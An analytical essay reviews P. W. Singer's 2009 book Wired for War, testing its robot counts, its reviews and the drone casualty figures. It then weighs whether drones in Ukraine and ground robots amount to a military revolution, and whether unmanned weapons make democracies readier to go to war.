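# P. W. Singer's Wired for War and the claim that robots are revolutionizing warfare

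## What Wired for War argued, and on what evidence

*Wired for War: The Robotics Revolution and Conflict in the 21st Century* is a 2009 book by the American political scientist Peter W. Singer about the robots and remotely flown aircraft that US forces had begun using in Iraq and Afghanistan. Singer, who has a doctorate in government from Harvard, was then a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He had already written *Corporate Warriors* (2003), on private military companies, and *Children at War* (2005), on child soldiers, and had coordinated the defense policy task force of Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. He spends the first half of the book on the machines and the people who build them, and the second half on how the machines may affect politics, law and the lives of soldiers.

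Singer's main claim is that robots change who fights wars as well as how wars are fought. In *Wired for War*, a talk he gave in February 2009 at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he argued that every earlier revolution in war, including the machine gun and the atomic bomb, involved a weapon that reached further, fired faster or made a bigger explosion. Robots do this too, but only humans had fought wars for some 5,000 years, and he said that this monopoly "is breaking down in our lifetime."

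Singer argues that robots are changing warfare in two ways. Machines take over jobs that soldiers used to do, and the people who still fight do so differently, like the drone pilots he calls "cubicle warriors", who fire missiles from a base in their own country and go home to their families for dinner. In 2009 he had much better evidence for the second change. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university where he lectured on the book, quotes him as saying that a single Reaper, a large armed drone, needed 68 people to service and operate it. With that many staff, the Reaper moved people away from the fighting but hardly replaced them.

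Singer's historical comparisons don't quite agree with each other. At the Carnegie Council he likened robots to the coming of the atomic age and thought they might matter more. In *Robots at War*, an excerpt from the book in the *Wilson Quarterly*, Singer (2009) preferred a much more modest comparison with the early tanks, airplanes and submarines of the First World War, and conceded that those inventions "didn't really change the fundamentals of war." He follows both comparisons with two warnings, that leaders will choose war more readily when machines take the risks, and that people are gradually giving up the decision to fire.

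### Terms

An unmanned system is a military vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, whether someone steers it remotely or it partly runs itself. A drone is an unmanned aircraft. In 2009, remote human crews flew nearly all armed drones. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine carries out a task without human direction, and it can vary by task, so a machine that largely steers itself may still need a person to fire its weapons.

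People usually describe a weapon's autonomy by the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must order each attack. A human on the loop can only supervise and override. With the human out of the loop, no person has any part in the attack. Singer uses "robot" for machines all along this range, and the word can mislead. Major Franklin Rosenblatt, in a very favorable review of *Wired for War* for military lawyers, still remarked that many machines called robots do not live up to the name.

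### Counts, machines and interviews

Reviewers most often repeated the book's robot counts. US forces went into Iraq in 2003 with no robots on the ground. They had 150 by the end of 2004 and 2,400 by the end of 2005. The number reached about 5,000 by the end of 2006, according to a line from the book that the political writer Matthew Yglesias quotes in The American Conservative's *Killer Robots*, and was projected to reach as many as 12,000 by the end of 2008. Growth was fast but already slowing. The count rose sixteenfold in 2005, roughly doubled in 2006, and was then projected to grow by a factor of 2.4 over two years.

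In February 2009 Singer told the Carnegie Council that the United States now had 12,000 robots on the ground, stating as fact what had earlier been a projection. That autumn John Jackson, a professor at the US Naval War College, summarized the book in *More than Three Laws of Robotics* (2009) and wrote that Singer speaks of 13,000 ground robots in military service around the world. If both numbers were right, almost every military ground robot in the world was in Iraq, so the 12,000 is probably best read as an upper estimate.

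A bigger problem with the drone count is that Singer compares the "handful" of drones in the 2003 invasion with 5,300 in 2008, although the first number covers aircraft in one campaign and the second covers every drone the US military owned. A fair comparison would need the total inventory for 2003. The 5,300 also combines the Predator, nearly the size of a Cessna, with the Raven, a drone just over three feet long that soldiers launch by throwing it. Listeners and readers soon confused the total inventory with the number deployed in a single war. A questioner at the Carnegie Council asked about "the 5,300 drones in Afghanistan", and Singer did not correct the mistake.

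The counts do show that the Pentagon bought these machines in quantity and that units in the field used them, but not whether the machines helped to win anything. The same questioner raised this issue, observing that drones were reportedly succeeding against al-Qaeda while the war in Afghanistan was going badly. Singer replied that drones offer great capabilities, such as watching a village for days and killing leaders without risking troops. He then wondered whether a 12-year-old who sees such a strike will grow up to join the fight, and admitted that no one had a good answer.

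The machines themselves are the most solid part of the evidence, and four of them carry most of the argument. The PackBot, which the Boston-area company iRobot makes, is a 42-pound tracked robot about the size of a lawn mower, with cameras and a jointed arm. Bomb disposal teams drove it up to suspected roadside bombs so that no soldier had to walk there. Singer opens the book with the loss of one, worth $150,000, and the relief of the Navy chief in command at having no bereaved mother to write to. SWORDS is an armed version of another bomb disposal robot, the TALON, and its users could fit it with a rifle, a machine gun, or a grenade or rocket launcher. (The first ground robot to kill in Iraq was a humbler thing, a $5,000 scouting robot on which soldiers had improvised a mount for an anti-personnel mine.)

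The Predator drone could stay in the air for 24 hours and fire Hellfire missiles. It took off from bases in the war zone while its pilot and sensor operator sat in trailers about 7,500 miles away, mostly in Nevada. Each Predator cost just under $4.5 million, and thirty cost as much as one F-35 fighter. The fourth machine, C-RAM (Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar), is a radar-guided Gatling gun that detects incoming shells and fires at them automatically, because no human gunner could react in time. It is by far the most autonomous of the four, though it shoots at shells rather than people. Singer credits it with stopping 70 percent of what it fires at, but in the excerpt he does not say who measured this or under what conditions.

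The PackBot is good evidence that a machine can replace a soldier in a specific, very dangerous task. It is weaker evidence for a robotic soldier, because a person steered it the whole time.

Singer also interviewed robot scientists and the science fiction writers who inspired them, 19-year-old drone pilots, four-star generals, Red Cross and Human Rights Watch staff working on the law, Iraqi insurgents, and journalists in Pakistan and Lebanon. These interviews are direct testimony about what people think of the machines. A senior Bush administration official told him that unmanned war plays to American strengths because "the thing that scares people is our technology." A Lebanese newspaper editor, speaking as a drone flew overhead, took it as proof that Americans and Israelis were cowards who were afraid to fight. Two conversations can't measure opinion in either country, but they show that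 the message people take from the machines can be very different from the one intended.

The interviews offer little evidence about the future beyond what people expected. In 2004 researchers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, surveyed officers and robotics scientists on when humanoid robots would begin to serve in infantry combat. The officers' average answer was 2025 and the scientists' was 2020, while Robert Finkelstein, an engineer who helped run the survey, thought robots would not match human soldiers until 2035. Some of the people Singer quotes also had a commercial interest in robots. Richard Bowyer, who reviewed *Wired for War* for the Australian Army, considered the first-hand accounts the book's strength but noticed how many of the retired admirals and senior officers in it had become vice-presidents of robot companies. Singer knew of the problem and told the Carnegie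 Council that the defense industry often has to oversell a technology to get anyone to buy it.

Singer himself sometimes oversold a little. In the same talk, he said that computing power doubles every two years and concluded that robots would have a billion times as much of it within 25 years. At that rate, computing power would grow by a factor of just under 6,000 in 25 years, and a billionfold increase would take 60 years.

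### Reviews

The book sold well, and armed forces recommended it to their members. Singer's own page for *Wired for War* lists it as a *New York Times* bestseller, a *Financial Times* non-fiction book of the year, and a selection on the professional reading lists of the US Navy, the US Army and the Royal Air Force. Jackson, who managed the Navy's reading program, confirms that the Navy listed it as a "recommended supplemental selection". He also made it the required text for a new Naval War College course he had designed on unmanned systems, so his warm review comes from someone with a stake in the subject. By the Naval Postgraduate School's count, Singer gave more than 75 presentations on the book, including to Congress and all three US military academies.

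Much of the commentary on *Wired for War* concerned its tone. The *Foreign Affairs* reviewer, quoted on Penguin's page for the book, found Singer's enthusiasm infectious and called the book "strategy for the Facebook generation." Bowyer found the preface slightly annoying and too eager. Rosenblatt called the book a masterpiece but thought its real excellence lay in the second part, where Singer's love of gadgets gives way to more thoughtful writing.

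Two reviewers criticized the book's substance. In *Frakin' Cool and Winning Wars*, a review for the *Small Wars Journal*, Goldich (2009) recalled General Norman Schwarzkopf's remark, after commanding the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, that the Americans would have won even if the two sides had swapped equipment. If Schwarzkopf was right, counting machines does little to predict who wins. Yglesias thought that too many people in the book were looking for technical solutions to political problems. He argued that Pakistanis resented Predator strikes because no country likes another to bomb its territory, and that a pilot in the cockpit would not have changed that. This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain the contempt of the Lebanese editor, who complained precisely that nobody was in the cockpit.

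Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist at George Mason University, wrote the most searching review, in American Scientist (2009). He wrote that for the first 180 pages Singer acts as "a sort of curbside barker for the military robotics community," but he found the later pages as intelligent as Singer's earlier books. He admired the discussion of what riskless war might do to a democracy, and he thought senior Pentagon officials should be required to read the chapter on law. There Singer considers questions such as whether a drone pilot in Nevada is a lawful target and who is responsible for a war crime caused by a software bug.

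Even in the half of the book he thought good, Gusterson found Singer too ready to believe the Pentagon. Singer writes that a "pain ray" that heats the skin does no permanent harm, but much of the research behind that assurance was secret. Singer also praises drones that can watch the back of a house for a "bad guy" escaping as troops enter at the front. Gusterson asks how an operator thousands of miles away knows that the person running is not simply terrified.

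Gusterson traced the fault to Singer's choice of interviewees. The chapter on roboticists who refuse military money is the shortest in the book, and Gusterson compared the result to a study of nuclear weapons by someone who had never spoken to the scientists campaigning against them. He called the book "largely an insider's critique." That is a little harsh, since Singer had also sought out insurgents and human rights lawyers. They could discuss how the machines look to people underneath them, or what the law allows, but they could not check a claim about a pain ray or a shoot-down rate. For that, Singer did rely on the people who build and buy the machines. Gusterson also disliked the book's breezy style, which Singer had already explained at the Carnegie Council as a deliberate, small "insurgency" against a field that makes important subjects dry.

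### The figure of 700 civilians

Gusterson's most concrete evidence was an estimate that US drones in Pakistan had killed 14 Taliban and 700 civilians, for which he cited David Kilcullen, an adviser to General David Petraeus. The estimate traces back to *Drone Attacks* (Mir 2009), an article that the Pakistani journalist Amir Mir published that April. Using figures compiled by Pakistani authorities, Mir reported that 60 strikes since January 2006 had killed 701 people, of whom 14 were wanted al-Qaeda leaders and 687 were "innocent Pakistani civilians". Because these two groups add up to the total, everyone who was not a wanted leader must have been counted as a civilian, including all the ordinary Taliban fighters.

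Kilcullen repeated the figure to Congress, saying that drone strikes had killed 14 "senior Al Qaeda leaders" and 700 civilians, according to Common Dreams' *Stopping Pakistan Drone Strikes Suddenly Plausible* (2009). In May, he and Andrew Exum restated it in the *New York Times* as 50 civilians killed for every militant. Their article, *Death from above, outrage down below*, added that the Pakistani press had probably undercounted militant deaths and overcounted civilian ones. Gusterson's review repeats the estimate without that caveat and changes the 14 senior leaders to 14 Taliban, as if drones had killed no other fighters.

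Other counts support Mir's total but not his count of civilians. In *The Drone War*, Bergen and Tiedemann (2009) estimated that around 600 people had been killed since 2006 and judged it impossible to establish that most were civilians. By October they had a fuller tally from news reports, published in *Revenge of the Drones* (2009), of between 750 and 1,000 dead, including 250 to 320 civilians, or about a third. The *Long War Journal*, an American blog, put the civilian share at a tenth. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism later examined the strikes one by one. Its record, Airwars' *The Bush Years*, lists 167 to 332 civilians among 410 to 595 people killed between 2004 and January 2009, which is nearer to half.

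None of these figures is firm, because fighters in the region wore no uniforms, militants had reason to call every victim a civilian, and officials had reason to call every victim a militant. Mir's figures still have some value, since he reports 98 civilians killed in two strikes in 2006, which is within the Bureau's range of 90 to 100. But he was wrong to treat all the other strikes the same way.

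Gusterson's point holds even with the smaller numbers. Discussing Israel's experience, Singer had told the Carnegie Council that such systems can kill an enemy's leaders "in a very precise manner that limits civilian casualties." By Bergen and Tiedemann's count, about a third of the people American drones killed in Pakistan were civilians.

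## Whether robots have revolutionized war

Military historians and analysts use the word "revolution" more strictly than Singer does. A common starting point is *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 article in The National Interest by the American defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich. He counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. In his account, a revolution requires a combination of new technology, weapons that use it, new ways of fighting and new kinds of military organization. Together they must change the character of war by making armed forces dramatically more effective, often by a factor of ten or more.

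His clearest example is 1940. Britain and France had about as many tanks as Germany, of about the same quality, and they had modern aircraft and radios too. But only the Germans had worked out how to use all of these together and created units to do it.

Singer's test is whether a technology changes who fights, and he told the Carnegie Council that no earlier revolution had done so. But at least two of the revolutions on Krepinevich's list did. In the fourteenth century, English archers and Swiss pikemen, who were common infantry, ended the dominance of armored cavalry. After 1789, mass conscription filled France's armies with citizens who would fight for the nation more willingly than their predecessors had fought for the crown. Singer could reply with a narrower but still large claim, that these revolutions changed only which people fought, whereas robots might mean that people do not fight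 at all.

The two tests can give different answers. Robots could transform how armies win battles while people still did all the fighting by remote control, or they could take over dangerous chores without affecting who wins. The robot counts in *Wired for War* mostly show that robots have become common, which is not enough to meet either test.

### The atomic bomb or the First World War

Singer's comparisons of robots to nuclear weapons and to the tanks and aircraft of the First World War support different answers about whether robots change how armies win. Krepinevich counts nuclear weapons as a military revolution, one so radical that nearly everyone recognized it at the time. He treats the First World War as the late stage of an older revolution in railways, telegraphs and rifled guns, and dates the revolution in tanks, aircraft and radio to the twenty years after the war. This fits Singer's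 concession that the war's new weapons did not change its fundamentals.

In *Special Abu Muqawama Interview* (May 2009), on the blog of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Singer took his First World War comparison further. He said there were about as many ground robots as the British had tanks in 1918. If the comparison holds, the "robotics revolution" of his subtitle had not happened yet, but one might follow in a couple of decades if armies reorganized around the machines. Enough time has now passed to check this.

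### How the forecasts turned out

Singer's forecast of a billionfold gain in computing power within 25 years was badly wrong, since the rule he cited, a doubling every two years, gives a gain of only about 5,800 times. A billionfold gain would require a doubling every ten months. The figure probably came from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who was then predicting a billionfold gain over about a quarter of a century, assuming that the doublings would speed up. Singer seems to have attached Kurzweil's total to the slower and better-known rule.

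Little of Singer's thesis depends on the number. Zagorodnyuk (2026) writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that the drones that now matter most are deliberately simple machines built from commercial parts, and that people still supply most of the intelligence. Only replacing human fighters requires machines that can operate without a person, and nobody has shown that a factor of 5,800 would be too small even for that.

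The book's forecasts for specific dates, most of which Singer reported rather than made, also did badly. The US Army expected that by 2015 it could reorganize many of its units into the brigades of Future Combat Systems, a $230 billion program. Each brigade would have had 330 unmanned vehicles, 300 manned ones and more than 100 drones. The Pentagon cancelled the program in 2009, the year the book came out. A 2005 report by the military's Joint Forces Command suggested that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years, but in April 2026 Zagorodnyuk still considered fully autonomous weapons immature.

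The officers who expected humanoid infantry by 2025 and the scientists who expected it by 2020 were also wrong. Singer had told CNAS that he doubted those dates. Finkelstein's date of 2035 has not arrived yet. The officers predicted the order of events better than the timing. They expected robots to take over mine clearance first, then reconnaissance, artillery spotting, and supply, and infantry combat only after those.

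Singer was right that drones would spread. His count of countries working on military robotics was 42 in the excerpt and 43 "other countries" in the talk, and it measured research rather than ownership. But he also told the Carnegie Council that anyone could build something like the Raven at home for about $1,000, and that Hezbollah had already flown four drones at Israel. In The Diplomat (2016), however, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli called the conventional fear of drone proliferation misplaced.

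Since then Iran has developed the Shahed, a cheap long-range attack drone. Russia has sent almost a thousand of them at Ukraine in a single night, and Iran has used them against US forces and the infrastructure of American allies in the Middle East. Zagorodnyuk also describes states and armed groups using drones in the Gaza war and in Africa, often in place of an air force. When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, intercepting them cost far more than the drones themselves.

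Singer made his best forecast in the CNAS interview, when he asked whether it might be better to have "large numbers of tiny systems that cost little", which small firms would design, build and constantly update. He wondered whether the United States, which favors big, expensive machines, would then lose the revolution it had started. His description of small firms and cheap systems fits Ukraine's drone industry much better than the Army's plans did. He later warned in Defense One's *The awful arithmetic of our wars* (2025) that the United States could not afford to win a single battle unless it learned to fight far more cheaply.

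### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone production shows that robots have become common in war. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Zagorodnyuk gives a lower total, 4 million drones of all kinds, so the figures are approximate. Even at his rate, Ukraine made as many drones in about half a day as the US military owned in 2008.

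Ukraine's drone output has kept rising. The country planned to produce 7 million drones in 2026, according to the Small Wars Journal. In October its defense ministry said that deliveries through its procurement agency had grown to almost 3.7 times their level a year earlier (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026).

It is harder to say whether drones have changed how armies win. Zagorodnyuk, who was Ukraine's defense minister in 2019 and 2020, argues that they have, and that Ukraine meets the criteria for a revolution in military affairs. In his account, the precision weapons that the United States showed off in the 1991 Gulf War were few and expensive, so armies used them in place of large numbers. Cheap drones offer both precision and large numbers. Ukraine links them through Delta, a system that combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors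 and soldiers into one shared map, which can cut the time between seeing a target and hitting it to minutes or even seconds.

An army facing drones cannot gather for an attack without taking heavy losses before it reaches the enemy. Russia has mostly given up large formations and now often attacks with only a handful of soldiers at a time. Control of the air at higher altitudes no longer protects troops from drones flying a few dozen meters above them. Ukraine has also reorganized, creating separate drone units and brigade workshops that modify drones within weeks or days.

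These are the new ways of fighting and new organizations that Krepinevich required. The tenfold gain in effectiveness that he also required is harder to establish. Zagorodnyuk reports that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. Taken at face value, these figures mean that drone units inflict at least 16 times as many casualties per person as the rest of the force. But the rest of the force includes medics and drivers, as well as the infantry who keep the enemy away from the drone crews, so the ratio overstates the drones' contribution. It also compares parts of one army with each other, whereas Krepinevich's test is whether the whole army has become more effective than its predecessors.

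Other figures are similarly high, though most come from one side in the war. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, another former Ukrainian defense minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent. This figure counts strikes rather than casualties, so it does not contradict the 80 percent.

### The case for continuity

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the best-known argument against a revolution, which Military Times (2023) summarized. He compared tank losses in Ukraine, which many people took as a sign that the tank was obsolete, with losses in earlier wars. Each side in Ukraine had lost a little over half its prewar tanks in 18 months. In 1943, Germany lost 113 percent of the tanks it had at the start of the year, and in 1918 Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at Amiens, but few people concluded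 from those losses that the tank was obsolete.

Biddle also calculated that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He called this a steady improvement and argued that it was not greater because soldiers adapt. They spread out, dig in, hide, and jam the new weapons' guidance.

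He wrote before drones dominated the war, and his calculations assume that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties. The tank figures are also dated. By October 2025 vehicles could hardly move within 15 kilometers of the front, according to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*. An army that keeps its tanks back will lose fewer of them, so a modest loss rate no longer shows that tanks are performing their old role.

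His measure of casualties per round, however, still supports his view. Ukrainian drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October 2026, according to *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), a report from the Ukrainian military news agency ArmyInform. If Ukraine was on course to make 7 million drones that year, it had made nearly 6 million by then, which gives about five casualties per hundred drones. This estimate is crude, since many drones are used only for surveillance and others were probably still in stock, but it suggests that a drone is no deadlier than a shell was in 2023, and that the large change is in how many precise weapons a fairly poor country can make.

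In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) count Singer among those who believe in a drone revolution. They divide this belief into three claims: drones favor the attacker because they can slip past air defenses, their low price lets weak states catch up with strong ones, and they eliminate close combat. They found that all three claims failed when tested against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Air defenses and jamming could stop drones, and using drones well required skilled people and expensive supporting equipment.

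Calcara and colleagues studied only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, so their results may not apply to the small ones that dominate in Ukraine. Two of their conclusions have held up there. Infantry still fight at close quarters, and drones have not favored the attacker, although the reason is almost the opposite of the one they gave. Drones work so well that whoever moves gets hit. Their conclusion about weak states seems to have held up less well, because cheap drones have greatly helped Ukraine hold off a larger army.

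Another objection is that Ukraine is a special case. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, argued in Foreign Affairs that small drones are so effective there because neither side controls the air and both lost their best armored units early. Zagorodnyuk thinks that the drones themselves prevent large attacks. The timing supports Bronk's account of how the stalemate began, since he dates the end of large-scale maneuver to mid-2023, before Ukraine was making drones by the million. But the timing does not show that armies could start maneuvering again now, with drones watching every road. A war between two armies with strong air forces might go differently, and Iran's attacks on American forces and their allies only partly test that.

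Some skeptics set too high a standard for a military revolution. Amos Fox, whose argument appears in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, calls drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they cannot take or hold ground. Artillery cannot hold ground either, but Krepinevich credits it with a revolution. The Modern War Institute at West Point correctly objects that gunpowder, tanks and other celebrated weapons never made older forms of military power obsolete, but a revolution in Krepinevich's sense doesn't require that.

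In *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, Pettyjohn (2024) predicted more cautiously that drones would not decide who wins the war. Nothing since has refuted that prediction. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, makes the boldest opposing claim in Noema's *AI & Drones*, where he calls this "the largest revolution in military affairs in history". Schmidt (2025) discloses that he invests in companies supplying drones to Ukraine. Krepinevich's criteria support a conclusion between the two. Drones have changed how armies fight on this front, mainly to the defender's advantage, but it is too early to say that they have changed how wars are won.

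Singer has lost patience with the question. In Defense One's *The AI revolution is already here* (2024), he compared the debate over evolution and revolution to medieval scholars counting angels on the head of a pin. An observer of the Spanish Civil War, he wrote, could have noticed the rifles and trenches and concluded that little was changing, or could have noticed the tanks, radios and airplanes. He repeated the comparison in *The future of war* (Singer and Tavberidze 2026). The point is fair about the 1930s, but it is useful only in hindsight, and it is odd coming from an author who put "revolution" in his subtitle. It does fit his earlier comparison well. In 2009 he thought robots had reached the equivalent of 1918, and he now puts them in the late 1930s, just before tanks revolutionized war.

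### Whether robots replace soldiers

Ground robots are the best test of Singer's claim about who fights, because they do jobs that soldiers would otherwise do on foot. Ukrainian ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). A battalion commander said that robots carried about 80 percent of the Third Army Corps' frontline supplies, EconoTimes reported in *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*.

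Combat is a small part of what ground robots do. In the units that use them most, about 19 in 20 of their tasks are supply or evacuation, according to Farr's *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (2026). Farr draws on a longer study, Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026).

Robots have carried out assaults without infantry. In the Singer and Tavberidze interview, Singer discusses one near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, where robots took a Russian trench and no Ukrainian soldier crossed the line. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced what he called the first capture of a position by ground robots and drones alone, and The Decoder reports that the Russians there surrendered. A much bigger attempt failed when Russian drones defeated 28 armed ground robots that Ukraine had sent at Russian lines without soldiers,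 according to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe expects Ukraine to try again, since it is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

Even the successful robot operations needed people. Operators controlled the robots from a distance, crews behind the lines maintained them, and infantry still has to hold whatever the robots capture, as IntelliNews' *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first* points out. For this reason, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that ground robots do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs. Remote control reduces the danger to people much faster than it reduces the number needed, because an operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot. The Reaper, with its crew of 68, had already shown the same pattern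 in 2009.

This falls well short of ending the human monopoly on fighting, and Singer's recent language is more cautious. Singer (2025), in *An Army of Humans and Machines Working Together*, expects the US Army's future machines to work for soldiers, alongside them, and "even in certain roles replace a soldier". The clearest such role in Ukraine so far is driving supply trucks.

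## Whether unmanned weapons make war easier to start

Singer thinks that taking soldiers out of danger has a political price. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Democracies avoid many wars because their citizens do not want to lose their own soldiers.
2. Unmanned systems let a government fight without risking soldiers.
3. Citizens then object less to war, and leaders grow overconfident about what force can achieve.
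4. So democracies will use force more often.

The argument that unmanned weapons make war easier to start applies to remotely controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones, because a drone flown by a full crew in Nevada removes the risk just as well. Human Rights Watch later used the argument against autonomous weapons.

Singer credits Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the source of democratic peace theory, with the idea that citizens restrain their governments. On this view, people who will have to fight a war and pay for it are more careful about starting one than a king who does neither. Most scholars today defend a narrower claim, that democracies rarely fight each other. Drone strikes on militants could not disprove that claim, but Singer needs only Kant's reasoning about who bears the burdens of war. He thinks this restraint had weakened long before robots. About 11 percent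 of Americans served in the Second World War, but by the 2000s the country had no draft, sold no war bonds, and had cut taxes in wartime. Robots would remove the one burden that some families still bore, the risk of losing a relative in combat.

Singer thinks combat video makes this worse. By the middle of 2007, YouTube had more than 7,000 clips of fighting in Iraq, many of them filmed by drones. Soldiers called these clips "war porn", and someone had set a clip of a Predator strike to the pop song "I Just Want to Fly". Singer compares the clips to sports highlights, which show the dunks and leave out the rest of the game. He concedes that video could also bring the public closer to a war, and his evidence for the harmful effect is a handful of anecdotes.

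Singer argues that new weapons have often made leaders overconfident. People believe that robots favor the attacker, and companies oversell them. A country with a lead in robotics may also want to use it before others catch up. Lawrence Korb, an assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan, told Singer to expect "more Kosovos and less Iraqs". Korb expected fewer invasions and more punishment from afar, as in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without sending in ground troops. Singer warns that even this might be too hopeful, because the lure of an easy war helped get the United States into Iraq, and robots could make the next invasion look easy too.

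Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, take a more formal version of the argument from bargaining theory. Suppose two states quarrel over land worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose the equivalent of 20 in the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 30 to each, so both prefer any deal that gives the first state between 30 and 70. If drones cut the first state's losses to 5, it will refuse anything below 45. The range of acceptable deals shrinks, and talks can fail more easily. But some deals remain, so the state without drones may concede more rather than fight.

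The argument that unmanned weapons make war easier to start assumes an enemy who cannot hit back. It fits drone strikes on militants in Pakistan much better than the war in Ukraine, where both armies have drones and still lose soldiers in huge numbers.

### Whether casualties restrain democracies

The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties rose, steeply at first and then more slowly. Later work reviewed by Walsh and Schulzke suggests the pattern is less regular. The United States withdrew from Somalia after 18 soldiers died in a single battle, but James Burk found that support had dropped before the battle. He also found that Americans became more willing to fight in Lebanon after the bombing of the Marine barracks there. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler concluded that casualties matter to voters,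 but less than whether a war seems justified and likely to succeed. More than 70 percent of Americans favored invading Iraq with ground troops in 2003.

So the public is less afraid of casualties than Singer assumes. But officials decide when to fight, and they believe the public is very afraid of casualties, so Singer may still be right that unmanned weapons make war easier to start.

People react less strongly to losing a machine than to losing a pilot. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American pilot, Scott O'Grady, who hid from them for six days while the news covered the story heavily. Hardly anyone noticed when the United States lost a Predator over Bosnia later that summer.

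### Survey experiments

When Singer repeated his argument in 2012, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked for concrete evidence that weapons fired from a distance make conflict more likely, according to *The Drones and Democracy Debate* (2015), a course blog post. Walsh and Schulzke's experiments are the most direct attempt to provide such evidence.

In one survey experiment, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults imagined that they were the secretary of defense and chose one plan of attack from each pair they were shown. The plans varied at random in the weapon, the target, the goal, the chance of success, the risk to civilians and the views of allies. Respondents preferred drone strikes to ground troops, but the weapon mattered less than a good chance of success or a high risk of killing civilians. They did not significantly prefer drones to crewed aircraft.

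In another experiment, people read a mock news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, the odds of stronger support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones. In a second sample of 1,202, recruited online, they were about 35 percent lower. Again, support was not significantly higher for drones than for crewed aircraft.

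This weakens Singer's claim, because it suggests that air power had already lowered the threshold for war and that removing the pilot lowered it little further. Korb's own example also suggests this, since NATO fought over Kosovo with crewed bombers and used its Predators only to look for targets.

The Yemen experiment also bears on overconfidence. People who read about drones expected fewer American casualties than people who read about paratroopers, but they did not think the attack more likely to succeed. In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke looked for moral hazard, meaning that people support riskier fights because they would lose little if the fights failed. They did not find it, but people who expected a precise strike with few civilian deaths felt more regret when civilians died. Precise weapons may therefore create a political problem as well as remove one.

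Even drones' modest advantage over ground troops in public support may not be real. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, pointed out that leaders may pick drones for missions that would be especially dangerous on foot, so respondents can infer something about the mission from the choice of weapon. In three new experiments, they led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice, and support for drones and for ground troops was then the same. This corrected the result of the earlier study, which Walsh had co-written. *Prone to Drone*, a Purdue University dissertation, however, reports that people see drones as less risky than ground forces and so support military action more.

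On balance, the experiments show a small effect at most. But they may miss part of what worries Singer. He complains that the public stops paying attention, and someone who has just read a news story about an attack is paying attention to it.

### Pakistan and Libya

Singer's best evidence of inattention is in *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?*, his 2012 article in the *New York Times*. One of Barack Obama's advisers called the decision to send Navy SEALs into Pakistan for the 40-minute raid that killed Osama bin Laden the "gutsiest call" of any recent president. The United States had also carried out more than 300 drone strikes in Pakistan, but Congress had never voted on them. Singer wrote that he supported most of the strikes but objected to how the country was deciding to carry them out.

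The comparison is striking because the country and the president are the same but the weapon differs. Secrecy explains some of the contrast, though, since the CIA ran the drone campaign covertly. The number of strikes also did not keep rising as drones improved. By Walsh and Schulzke's figures, it rose from four in 2007 to about 120 in 2010, then fell to 48 in 2012 as civilian deaths drew criticism in Pakistan and Washington tightened its rules.

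Singer's other case is the air campaign against Muammar Qaddafi's government in Libya, which the United States joined in March 2011. The War Powers Resolution, a Vietnam-era law, requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities" to get authorization from Congress within 60 days or stop. The Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because the United States had no troops on the ground and faced neither casualties nor "a serious threat thereof."

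American drones began flying over Libya on April 23 and carried out at least 146 strikes, continuing well past the deadline. They also found targets for most of NATO's crewed jets. When Qaddafi's forces shot down an unmanned Navy helicopter in June, Singer writes, the next day's newspapers did not mention it.

Singer concludes that unmanned systems were critical both to starting the Libya operation without Congress and to continuing it. The first half of this claim doesn't fit his own dates, because American forces had been bombing Libya with crewed aircraft and cruise missiles for a month before the drones arrived. The drones may have helped Obama continue the war, but he started it without them. Kosovo again weakens Singer's argument, because that bombing lasted 78 days and Congress never authorized it.

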